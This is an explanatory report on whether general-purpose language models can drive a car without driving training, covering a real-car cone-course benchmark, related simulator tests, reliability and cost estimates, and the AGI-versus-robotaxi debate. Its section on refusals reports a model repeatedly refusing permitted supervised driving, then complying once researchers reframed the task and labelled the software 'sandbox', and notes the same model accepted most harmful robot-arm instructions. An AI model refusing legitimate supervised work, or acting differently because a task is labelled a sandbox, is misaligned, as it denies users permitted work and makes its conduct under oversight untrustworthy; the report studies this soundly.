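| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 6% | 0:38 | 4 | 46% | Same place |
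| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 6% | 0:27 | 2 | 36% | Same place |

Eight of the eleven attempts ended before the car had completed the opening turn.

Progress is the furthest point the car reached along the course's centre line while within four metres of it. A three-metre limit would change one result, lowering the score for GPT-6 Astra's first attempt from 49 percent to 17, because the car swung up to 5.4 metres from the line before recovering. The ranking of the models is the same for any limit between four and six metres.

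The successful attempt has two published times. The car entered the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after the first command, which is the better measure of how long the driving took. The model called "stop_now" 21 seconds later, and the operator switched the system off at 5 minutes and 22 seconds, the official finish time.

Either way, the run was slow. It took 322 seconds, compared with 36 at the speed limit of 3.5 metres per second. Stops explain only part of the difference, since the car was moving for about 209 seconds. The main reason is that Astra never commanded a speed above 0.8 metres per second. This was sensible given the delay, because its commands typically came 12 seconds apart, and at full speed the car would have covered 42 metres, a third of the course, between commands.

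The leaderboard published by Ramabadran and colleagues lists the successful attempt at $7.74 for 6.6 million tokens, which works out at about $61 per kilometre. The paper's figure of $9.75 covers both of Astra's attempts. The number of tokens is high for 24 commands, probably because the application resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. The other three models cost between $0.65 and $3.95 for all their attempts.

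### What went wrong in the ten failures

The most common problem was working out where the lane was. The course began with a diagonal line of small coloured cones, and in all eight attempts that ended at the opening turn, the model misjudged which side of that line to drive on. After its second attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote, "I picked the wrong side of the boundary again." Sol had assumed that a cone's colour showed which side of the lane it marked, as colours do in shipping channels and some motor sports, so it may have applied a general rule that was wrong here. Grok 4.6 drove straight into a gap between cones and then wrote, "The car is wider than the camera makes it look", although the prompt had included a warning about this.

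The other two failures happened much further on, and both came from poor planning. On its first attempt, Astra treated the car as lined up too soon and set a speed of 1.5 metres per second. It then applied full steering too late for the right turn. On its third attempt, Fable reached the same turn but applied only 30 percent steering, based on an image that was 20 seconds old.

Delay made all of this worse. The median time between a model's previous tool call and its next driving command was:

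| Model | Median delay |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 seconds |

Even with Astra, the quickest model, the car usually moved about four metres between the camera taking a picture and the model giving its command. Grok sent the last command of its second attempt 17 seconds after its last camera image, and the car had rolled 7.4 metres by then.

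The models could have kept the car moving smoothly by sending each command before the last one ran out, but they did this for only five of the 53 commands that followed an earlier one. In the other 48 cases, the earlier command had expired and the brakes were on or had already stopped the car. Fable, which never replaced a running command, kept the car moving for 15 percent of its second attempt.

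Stopping the car while the model decides what to do is safer than driving on without watching the road, but a model that stops before every turn starts each one late. Openpilot steers only when the car is moving, so the wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to get most of the way to a new position from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

The car and the prompt were partly to blame. Openpilot could typically turn the steering wheel only about 130 degrees, which gave a turning radius of around 16 metres, roughly three times that of a Corolla with the wheel fully turned. Such wide turns made small mistakes hard to correct. The speed control also overshot: in its last attempt, Sol set a speed of 1 metre per second and the car reached 2.8. The prompt gave a misleading example, in which a quarter turn at full steering and 1 metre per second takes about 60 seconds.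 The researchers' measurements imply about 25 seconds.

Nobody has reported how a person would do under the same conditions. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate a human driver would finish the course in well under a minute, which seems right for someone driving normally. A fairer comparison would be a person who saw only still pictures, typed steering percentages and waited several seconds for each command to take effect. That person would surely be slower. Without that test, it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the set-up.

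### Accurate diagnoses and repeated mistakes

All four models described their failures fairly accurately, but only two then drove better.

After its first attempt, Astra wrote that it should move in shorter steps, at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends. On its second attempt, it did this for the whole course and looked at the road 33 times instead of 13. Fable improved at reading the scene. It began its third attempt by stating that the diagonal line of cones belonged on its left, sent four commands with full left steering, and got past the turn that had stopped it twice.

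Grok and Sol wrote equally good plans. After its second attempt, Grok wrote "Overlap every command," but in its third, both follow-up commands arrived after the previous one had expired. Sol wrote that it would ignore the colours of the cones and follow the continuous line on its left. It then sent two commands to go straight, and the attempt again ended at 6 percent.

Other researchers have found the same gap between knowing and doing when language models play games. DrivingBench suggests one possible reason. A model can directly follow advice to drive more slowly and look more often, because speed is a number in the command and looking is a tool call. But to overlap commands, Grok had to predict how long its own thinking would take, and there is little sign that it could. Sol had to see the cones differently, and writing down a resolution to do so doesn't guarantee that it will.

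Memorisation alone doesn't explain Astra's and Fable's results well. Astra's first attempt ended at 49 percent, so the second half of its successful run covered ground it had never driven. Fable also went from 10 to 45 percent over unfamiliar ground. Both models must have used what they saw along the way. But the layout was the same each time, and the later attempts benefited from knowing how the course began. The researchers would have to move the cones between attempts to find out how much the models had learned about controlling the car in general.

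### How much one successful run can show

A single success is enough to show that a general-purpose model can complete a simple course, which was the weakest of the four meanings of "learn to drive". Astra succeeded in one of two attempts, which are too few to estimate reliably how often it would succeed. If the attempts had been independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 1 percent to 99 percent, but they were not, since the second followed from the first.

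The ranking of the models is also uncertain because each had only one conversation, and Fable's scores show how much attempts can vary. The models also ran in different applications, with different built-in instructions and delays, so DrivingBench compares combinations of model and application. Only Astra and Sol ran in the same version of Codex, so their scores (100 percent and 6 percent) are the cleanest comparison in the experiment.

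All four models ran at medium reasoning effort. A higher setting might have helped them read the cones correctly but would probably have lengthened the delay. The best setting for driving may therefore differ from the best setting for mathematics, where the problem doesn't change during the delay.

The leaderboard covers only these four models, and no one appears to have published reruns with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. Ramabadran and colleagues plan to run several independent trials per model, vary the reasoning effort, and build longer and harder courses.

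### Tests in which other software does the steering

DrivingBench is unusual because the model has to see, decide and steer while the car is moving. Three other tests give a general-purpose model only part of that job. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) studied two cars merging into one lane. *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models carry passengers across a simulated city. *VLN-AVP* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to find parking places in underground garages.

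| Test | What the model receives | What the model decides | What other software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Speeds and distances, as numbers | Acceleration | Keeps the car on its track |
| VehicleArena | Observations of the road, and a passenger's requests | Target speed, lane changes, turns at junctions | Works out the exact movements |
| Parking | Camera images, including recent pictures of signs | Forward, left, right or stop | Finds the lanes, plans the path and steers |

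The merging test comes closest to pure decision-making. Two cars approach the point where their roads join and neither has right of way, so the drivers must settle who goes first by speeding up or slowing down. Every simulated second, each model received the current speeds and distances and returned a plan for the next four seconds. Mohammad and colleagues were testing whether language models could stand in for human drivers in simulations, not whether they should control real cars.

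OpenAI's o3 had no collisions in 110 trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crashed in 25 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for pairs of people doing the same task. o3 avoided collisions partly by being very cautious, leaving an average gap of 9.3 metres at the merge, while people left 3.9.

Neither model used speed as people do. For a given gap between two cars' expected arrival times, people tend to let the slower car go first. The difference in speed had no clear effect on o3, while Gemini tended to let the faster car go first.

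The prompt also affected the results greatly. Removing the instruction to drive like a human cut Gemini's collisions from 25 to 15 percent. Removing the model's previous plan from the prompt also helped Gemini, but it made o3 start to crash. Each collision rate therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, and a better prompt might have changed the result considerably.

VehicleArena is a broader test, with junctions, pedestrians and other traffic. The best of nine models, Qwen3.8-Max, reached its destination in time on 65 percent of the 80 tasks that had a single AI driver. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 20 percent, although it had no collisions. It averaged 11 kilometres an hour, compared with 19 for Qwen3.8-Max, and apparently ran out of time.

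The deadline was strict, normally ten seconds after the simulator's own traffic program would have finished the trip or after the last planned event, whichever was later. A careful human driver might also miss it, so a late arrival doesn't necessarily mean bad driving. But the models also got in other vehicles' way. In matched runs with several AI drivers, fewer surrounding vehicles reached their destinations when any of the nine models was driving than when the simulator's program drove the same car.

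VehicleArena pauses traffic while a model chooses its next action, and the merging simulation presumably did the same. Both tests therefore remove the difficulty of acting in real time, which affected every attempt in the car park. Sol avoided every collision when the simulator handled the steering and paused for its decisions, but it crossed the cones within about 15 metres when it had to control the car by itself in real time.

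The parking system did run in real time on a real car. A trained network found the lanes from four cameras, a planner drew the paths the car could follow, and a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose a direction at each junction by reading signs. Gemini did not steer. Delay is therefore much less of a problem, because the system can request a direction from Gemini before the car reaches the junction and store the answer.

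In simulated copies of real garages, the car stopped in the right place on 65 percent of simple tasks, such as "go to the exit", and 45 percent of harder ones, such as finding a space with a charging point. The real car succeeded in 19 of 30 trials (63 percent). These rates are far below what a car owner would accept, even though software trained for the purpose did most of the driving.

Memory improved these results substantially. When the system kept recent pictures of signs, it chose the right direction at 85 percent of 20 difficult junctions, compared with 60 percent without them. It also built a simple map of each garage from earlier trips, with the user confirming whether it had reached the right place. Over 50 attempts in one garage, its success rate rose steadily, while a version without the map showed no clear improvement. The system achieved this lasting learning without any change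 to its weights, but it learned only the layout of one garage, which would not help it drive anywhere else.

Another option is to use a trained driving policy for routine driving and a general-purpose model only when the policy runs into trouble. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules check each plan the driving policy makes. If every plan fails, a general-purpose model picks a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing to make room, and ordinary software calculates the path.

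In a simulator, this improved the results of three different driving policies, mostly by preventing collisions. Some of the improvement came from extra detectors that the researchers trained to spot pedestrians and obstacles. Even so, the design makes good use of general-purpose models' broad knowledge of what to do in odd situations, and it doesn't need them to react quickly at every moment.

### Do answers about driving depend on the picture?

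Many researchers test vision-language models by showing them a road scene and asking questions about it. A good score can be misleading, because a model may guess the answer without using the picture. For example, if the question is whether a car is turning or going straight, a model that always answers "going straight" will usually be right, because most cars are going straight most of the time.

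DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, looked for this problem by damaging the pictures in 15 ways. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: when the picture was poor, models relied heavily on what is usually true. Their answers were confident and plausible, so a reader might not have noticed.

Mammen and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. They added glare, fog, motion blur or lens smears to pictures, then compared the models' answers with those for the clean versions. On questions from the French driving theory test, one small general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 56 percent right with clean pictures and between 54 and 56 percent with damaged ones. This could mean that the model copes well with damaged pictures or that it wasn't using the pictures much. The questions have two to four possible answers,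 so guessing could account for a fair part of the 56 percent.

The picture mattered more in a second set of questions, which asked models to count objects, identify them or say where they were. Glare reduced the same model's score from 42 to 30 percent. Mammen and colleagues conclude that the models make some use of damaged pictures, but that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Under glare, the average gap between Qwen3.5-9B's confidence and its accuracy was 63 percentage points. Misplaced confidence is arguably more dangerous in a driver than poor eyesight, since a driver who knows they can't see will slow down.

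The weaknesses Wei found in models' knowledge of traffic rules fit this pattern. Models did well on basic rules, which they could have learned from text alone, but worse on signs and road layouts.

Driving a real car is a stricter test than any of these, because the model can't fall back on a usual answer. Astra couldn't have got through three turns and into a parking area by guessing what cone courses are normally like, so the best model of September 2026 can clearly use what it sees to steer. But Sol's assumption about coloured cones looks very much like the habit DriveBench found, of relying on a plausible general belief instead of looking carefully.

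### Results that newer models may have overtaken

The merging study is the most likely to be out of date. It tested versions of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from April and June 2025, so Gemini's crash rate is weak evidence of how Google's current models would drive. DriveBench has the same problem, because the models it tested are at least a year old.

Most of the tests from autumn 2026 left out the strongest models. Mammen and colleagues chose models with no more than 10 billion parameters, because a car needs quick answers that take little computation. VehicleArena included Sol but neither Astra nor any version of Claude. The parking system used Gemini 3 Flash, which Google built for speed and low cost. None of these results shows that the best current models would fail at the same tasks.

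DrivingBench gives some idea of how quickly such results can become outdated. METR was testing Sol in June 2026, and by September Sol's successor had finished a course on which Sol never got past the first turn. Each model had only one trial, so luck may explain part of the gap between 6 and 100 percent, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Newer models aren't always better, though. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's own work, and it might not drive better either.

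The delay may remain a problem for longer than the mistakes about cones. Models have improved at hard problems partly by reasoning for longer before they answer, but driving requires quick reactions. Astra got around this by driving slowly enough to have time to think, which works in an empty car park but may not work in traffic.

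## What separates a slow lap of a car park from a licensed driver?

GPT-6 Astra's successful run meets the weakest of the four readings of "learn to drive". To meet the others, a general-purpose model would have to react faster, go much further between mistakes and cope with conditions that nobody has tested it in. Developers would also have to prove it was safe and make it affordable.

### Reaction time

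In the car park, Astra typically sent a driving command 4.9 seconds after its previous tool call, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 22.2 seconds. A driver typically starts to brake about 1.5 seconds after seeing something unexpected on the road. The table shows how far a car travels in those times. Astra averaged 0.4 metres per second on its successful run, and the test's limit was 3.5 metres per second. An ordinary speed in town is about 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres an hour.

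| Delay | At 0.4 m/s | At 3.5 m/s | At 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 1.5 seconds | 0.6 m | 5 m | 21 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4.9 seconds | 2 m | 17 m | 69 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 22.2 seconds | 9 m | 78 m | 311 m |

Hard braking from 14 metres per second on a dry road adds about 14 metres, so the person stops in 35 metres and Astra in 83. To react within the same 21 metres as the person, Astra would have to drive at 4.3 metres per second, or 15 kilometres an hour.

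These delays are medians, and a driver's slowest reactions matter more than the typical ones. Ramabadran and colleagues report that Fable once sent a command based on an image that was 55 seconds old. The car was nearly stationary, so the delay mostly wasted time. At 14 metres per second, the car would have travelled 770 metres in those 55 seconds.

Faster reactions alone would not be enough. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five general-purpose models 84 simulated robot tasks and paused the simulation while each model was thinking, for as long as it wanted. Eleven of the tasks involved driving. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both completed the same two, a courtyard and a hairpin course, and no model completed any of the other nine. Some of these tasks, such as getting through a moving gate, are harder than ordinary driving, and each model had only one attempt at each.

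*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay more directly by giving AI agents the same 54 robot tasks twice, once with the simulation paused while the agent was thinking and once with it running. Astra solved 23 tasks with the pauses and 17 without them, while Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4. Delay therefore reduced Astra's successes by about a quarter, but Astra failed more than half of the tasks even when the simulation paused.

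### Reliability

Astra's one success in two attempts fits almost any true success rate. The lower end of the 95 percent interval, about 1 percent, is the rate, p, at which two independent attempts would include at least one success only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − p)² = 0.025, so p = 0.013

The upper end, about 99 percent, follows by symmetry.

More attempts would narrow the range quickly at first. If Astra finished 29 independent runs in a row, we could be 95 percent confident that its success rate was above 90 percent. Showing that it was above 99 percent would take 299 successes in a row, or about 27 hours of driving and an affordable $2,300 at the cost of the successful run.

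But a driver that completed 99 percent of laps on this course would still be a poor one. The course is 127 metres long, so a ten-kilometre trip equals about 79 laps, and the chance of completing all of them would be 45 percent (0.99^79). New British drivers report roughly one collision every 25,000 miles, or about 317,000 laps. Most of Astra's mistakes might not cause a collision, since many roads have more room than a corridor of cones, but its error rate would still have to fall by a factor of thousands.

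### Passing a driving test

A British driving test includes about 40 minutes on the road. One serious fault is enough to fail, and an examiner who has to take control will normally record one. Across its two attempts, Astra spent 400 seconds at the controls and needed one intervention. At that rate, it would average six interventions per test and have a 0.25 percent chance of needing none. A driver would have to average 58 minutes between interventions to have an even chance of completing the 40 minutes without one. One intervention is far too few to estimate a rate from, and the test would be on busier roads, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much Astra would have to improve.

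The equipment used in the car park could not pass a driving test either. None of its three tools controls reverse gear or the indicators. The cameras don't cover the ground beside or behind the car, so the model couldn't check for a cyclist before turning. The steering system also can't turn the car tightly enough for many ordinary junctions. Engineers could fix all of this without training the model, but nobody knows how well a model would handle mirrors, reverse gear and traffic.

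Reading 3 is also hard to apply to a machine. Forty minutes is a very small sample of driving, and an examiner can rely on it only because people who handle a roundabout well can usually also recognise a flooded road or a child about to run out. A general-purpose model's abilities are much less even. Astra helped solve open problems in mathematics but drifted over a line of cones. Passing the same test would therefore be weaker evidence about a model than about a teenager, which is a good reason for regulators to ask for something else.

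### How many miles would prove that a model is safe?

Regulators set further requirements before they allow a car to drive unsupervised. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Neither approach depends on how the system learned to drive, so a general-purpose model that had never been trained to drive would have to meet the same requirements as any other system.

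It takes an enormous distance to show that fatal crashes are rare. Suppose a system has a fatal crash rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving N miles without one is approximately e^(−rN). If it does so, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record is the one that makes the chance 5 percent:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/N, or about 3/N

The latest US figure is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, for the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). Setting 3/N equal to this rate gives N = 294 million miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which would reduce the distance to 273 million miles. Some crashes kill more than one person, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths,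 and the distance needed is slightly longer.

One car driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take about 1,100 years to cover 294 million miles, and a thousand cars would take 13 months. One fatal crash during those miles would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles.

The test is also hard for a safe system to pass. A system exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5 percent chance of covering 294 million miles without a death. To have an even chance of passing, its fatality rate has to be less than a quarter of the average driver's.

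Developers can learn much sooner from less serious crashes. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. By the same formula, developers would need 14 million miles of driving, which a thousand cars would cover in about 20 days. But a machine may have a different mix of crashes from people, so few injuries don't guarantee few deaths.

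General-purpose models also change often. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of GPT-6 Astra's drive. A safety record for one version is only limited evidence of the next version's safety. A developer relying on such a record would probably have to keep one version in its cars for a year or more and test any replacement separately.

### The cost of each kilometre

Astra's successful attempt cost $7.74, and the car covered 134.7 metres, slightly more than the length of the course. That works out to $57 per kilometre and $87 an hour. The hourly rate is high for a driver but not absurd. The cost per kilometre is high mainly because the car was slow.

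Driving faster would not reduce the cost per kilometre in proportion, because a faster car needs more frequent decisions. Each of Astra's 24 commands cost about 32 cents. At 14 metres per second, one command every 1.5 seconds would cost about $15 per kilometre, and ten commands a second would cost about $230. Software that sent the model less of the earlier conversation each time could lower these figures.

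Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost here fell at the same rate, the $57 would become $4.40 after one year, 34 cents after two and less than 3 cents after three.

There are several reasons to doubt that it will. Epoch AI's trend is about answering test questions, where slow answers count as much as quick ones. A driver needs quick answers, and providers often charge more for speed. The trend also depends on cheaper models matching older, more expensive ones, which none has yet done on this course. Grok 4.6 cost only 65 cents for all three of its attempts, but it never got past the first turn. Finally, the estimate applies to a fixed achievement, and driving on roads would require far more than repeating the same lap.

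### Traffic, darkness, rain and refusals

None of the eleven attempts involved another road user. In traffic, a driver has to guess what others intend and respond while they are still moving. The simulated tests of merging and city driving cover some of this, but they mostly pause the simulation while the model decides.

Night and bad weather make a slow reaction more dangerous. Dipped headlights light up perhaps 50 metres of an unlit road. At 14 metres per second, a person who can stop in 35 metres would avoid an obstacle at the edge of that light, but a model that needs 83 metres would hit it even if it detected the obstacle as soon as it was lit. Rain lengthens the braking distance and puts drops on the lens, and a model's confidence can stay high when glare or dirt spoils the picture.

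It is harder to judge how a general-purpose model would handle rare events. Its training text includes descriptions of sinkholes, escaped horses and police officers directing traffic by hand, so it may be able to respond correctly in situations that a purpose-built driving system has never encountered. This is probably its most useful advantage over such systems. It would still have to recognise the situation and act in time, and nobody has tested whether it can do that on a real road.

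A model may also refuse to drive. While Ramabadran and colleagues were developing the test, Astra often refused to control a real car, even when told that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake. In one set of 16 conversations, it never drove. It started to cooperate when the researchers described the task in operational terms, removed most reminders that the car was real and put the word "sandbox" in the name of the control software.

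That solution suits an empty car park with a person ready to brake, but not a public road, where a driver should know that the pedestrians are real. The refusals may also be a poor guide to what the model considers harmful. In another experiment that Ramabadran and colleagues cite, Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. OpenAI could presumably train Astra to accept driving tasks, but that wouldn't teach it to steer.

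### Faster models

The most direct way to improve reaction time is to make the model faster. *FlashDrive* (2026) did this for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, partly by reusing work from the previous camera frames. The delay fell from 717 milliseconds to 151, with almost no loss of accuracy. A car moving at 14 metres per second would travel about 2 metres before getting a new plan, instead of about 10.

Astra would have to be about three times as fast to match a person's 1.5 seconds, and 32 times as fast to match the improved Alpamayo. A threefold gain seems easily achievable. But some of the delay is time spent reasoning, and cutting that time could make the driving worse. *AutoMoT* (2026), which compares the speed of several driving models, lists one that takes 1.1 seconds in its fast mode and 10.5 seconds in its slow mode.

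Making a model faster doesn't require driving data, so a faster general-purpose model would still count as not trained to drive. Alpamayo and AutoMoT don't qualify, because their developers trained them to drive. They show that a fairly large model can respond quickly, but not whether one without driving training would respond well.

### A slow model guiding a fast controller

Another option is to let the large model run slowly and have a small network handle the steering. *UniFS* (2026) describes this as the main approach to real-time robot control. Typically, the large model updates its plan one to five times a second, while the small network acts 20 to 50 times a second. The small network acts on an outdated plan if the two run at very different speeds, but the design saves little time if their speeds are similar.

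*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) tested the idea in the CARLA driving simulator. The earlier system ran its 7-billion-parameter model at every other time step and repeated the old command in between. The new one added a small network that runs every 50 milliseconds, using the latest camera image and the large model's most recent internal summary of the scene. The share of each route the car completed rose from 37 to 94 percent. Speed may not explain the whole gain, because the small network also predicted the car's path much more accurately than the large model did.

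In *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to using no driving data. They used a general-purpose model, without fine-tuning it, to give occasional high-level instructions to a small network trained by imitation. The small network was trained only on simple layouts with one traffic cone, but the combination handled other kinds of obstacle better than the small network did alone. The tests took place in the real world, but not in anything like ordinary traffic.

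Dong and colleagues' large model had no task-specific training, but the system as a whole did, because its controller learned from recorded driving. A hand-written controller would need no training, though its engineers would then have supplied much of the skill. Pairing a large model with a separate controller looks like one of the most practical ways to put a general-purpose model in a car. It answers LeCun's challenge less well, because the part that learned to steer is not the part with general knowledge.

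### Models that write or train their own driver

A model too slow to steer can write a program that steers for it. Wang and colleagues let agents choose how to control each robot. When the simulation paused for them, the agents controlled the robot directly in 61 percent of the attempts sampled. When it kept running, they used a program in 97 percent. The car park test did not allow this, because its prompt limited the models to the three driving tools. The test is well worth repeating with programs allowed, because a program can adjust the steering many times a second while the model looks further ahead.

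*COvolve* (2026) applies the idea to driving. A language model writes a short program that controls a car's steering, accelerator and brakes in the CARLA simulator, then revises it one change at a time to raise its score. The simulator gives the program the path along the centre of the lane, so it doesn't have to find the road from camera images, which was the hardest part in the car park. The program's target speed is up to 25 kilometres an hour.

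Programs can also store what an agent learns. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes an agent that revises its robot-control programs after failures and keeps the versions that work, without changing the model's weights. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to driving. Coding agents studied records of simulated drives and improved the code that coordinates a driving model with separate skills, such as passing an obstacle. On routes not used in this process, one model's driving score rose from 25 to 52 and another's from 22 to 47. The second gain is especially encouraging because Huang and colleagues developed the changes using only the first model. However, both models had already learned to drive, so the results don't show that this method can teach a model to drive.

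If a general-purpose model writes a driving program from what it already knows, its weights don't change, so the result counts as "no task-specific training". One can object that the program is the driver, and that a software engineer who wrote it would not have learned to drive. This objection matters more to the question of how people and models learn than to whether today's AI can get a car down the road without being trained to.

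Some tasks seem to need more than a hand-written program. Wang and colleagues included a football match in which the agent controls two humanoid robots joint by joint. In one version, the agent had a graphics processor, reinforcement learning software and an example of how to use it. Most agents trained a network to play, and four of 20 attempts won, all with trained networks. Without these tools, none of 20 attempts won. Astra won 10–8 with a trained network and lost 3–13 with a program it tuned by hand.

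A network trained in this way has had task-specific training, even if an AI did the training. It might still meet LeCun's demand for a car that can teach itself to drive, depending on whether simulated practice counts. The practice would have to be largely simulated, because agents benefit so much from starting again after a mistake, and a car that has hit something on a real road can't be reset. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, Astra's success rate rose from 28 to 53 percent when it could reset the simulation without limit. Giving it the exact position of every object helped less, raising the rate to 45 percent.

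### Updating the weights from practice

In the remaining route, the model drives and its developer uses the results to adjust its weights. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes a related experiment with two simulated robot arms and a gift box:

1. A frontier model wrote programs that could open the box and take out a named block. They had access to information that a real robot would not have, and succeeded from 97 percent of 2,048 starting positions.
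2. The researchers kept 1,000 successful attempts as examples.
3. They used these to train a small general robot model, π0.5, which received only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.

The small model's success rate rose from 0 to 53 percent, and it did about as well in conditions the examples didn't cover. It also matched Claude Opus 5.5 controlling the robot step by step, but took about two minutes per task instead of 29. If the examples also lasted about two minutes each, the training data totalled about 33 hours, well under the 70 that a British learner needs. But opening a box is much simpler than driving, and a 53 percent success rate would be far too low for driving on a road.

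Driving systems have used more data. Wayve used about 500 hours of data to adapt its system from British to American roads, though a company's development programme doesn't show the minimum a model would need.

This is task-specific training, so it can't support the claim that today's AI could drive without such training, but a few tens of hours of it would fit reading 2. No one appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to let a leading general-purpose model practise driving for 20 hours, update its weights, and test it on streets it has never seen. Only a developer could run it on the strongest models, because outsiders can't access their weights.

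## Does the ability to drive tell us how close AGI is?

Sceptics argue that AGI must be far away if machines still can't drive everywhere or learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. Enthusiasts can reply that GPT-6 Astra drove around a course of cones even though, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody had trained it to drive. How much either fact should change a forecast depends largely on how the forecaster defines AGI.

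### The robotaxi argument

Bouchard (2023), in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, argued that driving is a narrow skill that needs far less reasoning than AGI does, so machines should master it fairly early on the way to AGI. But in December 2023 no company had reached Level 5, meaning a car that can drive wherever and whenever a typical person could. Bouchard thought this would be surprising if AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035.

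The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a stricter version of the argument in May 2019. He reasoned that an AGI should be able to drive, so he called driving a "lower bound" on human-level intelligence. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's driverless car project, had said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as a forecast for Level 5 and concluded that AGI would take at least as long, which means 2049 at the earliest.

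The argument is valid if AGI includes driving, but the date depends on Urmson's forecast alone. He presumably assumed that human engineers would do the work. An AI that could do all cognitive work but not drive might solve the rest of the driving problem much faster than they could, which would shorten the 30 to 50 years.

Steven Byrnes, replying to Bouchard, pointed out how much can change in 12 years. At the end of 2011, neural networks were a neglected area of AI research and simple image recognition was still hard. He was arguing only against confident scepticism about AGI by 2035, and his point applies almost as well to the ten years to 2036.

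### Why driverless cars might lag behind chatbots

Bouchard listed six possible objections and said how plausible each seemed. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how plausible they seem now.

| Objection | Bouchard's rating, 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving itself needs something close to AGI | Highly plausible | Weaker, since purpose-built systems drive safely within set areas |
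| AI is improving so fast that AGI could closely follow Level 5 | Moderately plausible | Stronger, since most forecasters underestimated progress |
| There is too little driving data | Fairly implausible | Still implausible for ordinary driving |
| Robotics is too hard, or doesn't matter for AGI | Highly implausible | Stronger, since robots have improved less than chatbots |
| Cars can carry only small computers | The most plausible | Mixed, since small networks now drive well in simulation |
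| Cars can't learn by trial and error | Somewhat plausible | Weaker, since simulators provide much of the practice |

Bouchard took the last two objections from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2023 post, *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, defends the opposite view. Kokotajlo compared the network in a Tesla at the time to an ant's brain, and estimated that one ten times as large would add tens of thousands of dollars to the car's price and reduce its range by 6 percent. A chatbot runs in a data centre and has no such limit. But KE:SAI's small policy has since beaten the far larger Alpamayo 1 in simulation, so size may matter less for ordinary driving than Kokotajlo thought.

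The driverless cars of 2023 were also a poor test of what AI could do. Many used modular systems with hand-written rules, so their performance was weak evidence of what large end-to-end networks could do. In the LessWrong discussion of *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, one commenter added that Waymo had made the task easier than it is for people by using lidar, while Tesla had made it harder by using low-resolution cameras.

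The need for reliability better explains the lag. Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that cars and people were indestructible and bounced off each other. He thought robotaxis would probably have existed already in that world, with trips taking perhaps 20 percent longer because of the collisions. Most office work is closer to this imaginary world, since people can usually correct a bad email or a bug.

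Bouchard asked whether AGI wouldn't also need near-perfect performance. A commenter answered that scientists make many mistakes, but what they get right is still very valuable. That is true of research but not of surgery or air traffic control. AI could therefore automate research before it can drive everywhere, because research requires less reliability, but that doesn't make it any easier to build an AGI that can do every job.

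Legal and commercial problems also slow down driverless cars. One LessWrong commenter said that the remaining barriers were political and regulatory, since robotaxis already operated in San Francisco, Phoenix and six Chinese cities. That overstated how well the cars worked in 2023. Another commenter cited a *New York Times* report that remote workers helped Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, although Cruise's chief executive said this was how often the cars requested help. The commercial difficulties are still large. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

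Kokotajlo set clear criteria for judging whether AGI or robotaxis came first. AGI would be a program that could replace any remote worker and outperform the best people. Robotaxis would have to provide a million ordinary rides a day without anyone monitoring them, ready to take over. Commenters then pointed out that Cruise's total mileage was growing about tenfold a year, and one of them extrapolated this to nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo conceded that robotaxis were easier than he had thought, then partly changed his mind again after the report about remote workers. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in 2024.

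Neither side has won. In September 2026 Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California, about a twentieth of Kokotajlo's target of a million. Each of its roughly 4,500 cars would have to complete about 222 rides a day to reach that target. No AI meets his definition of AGI either.

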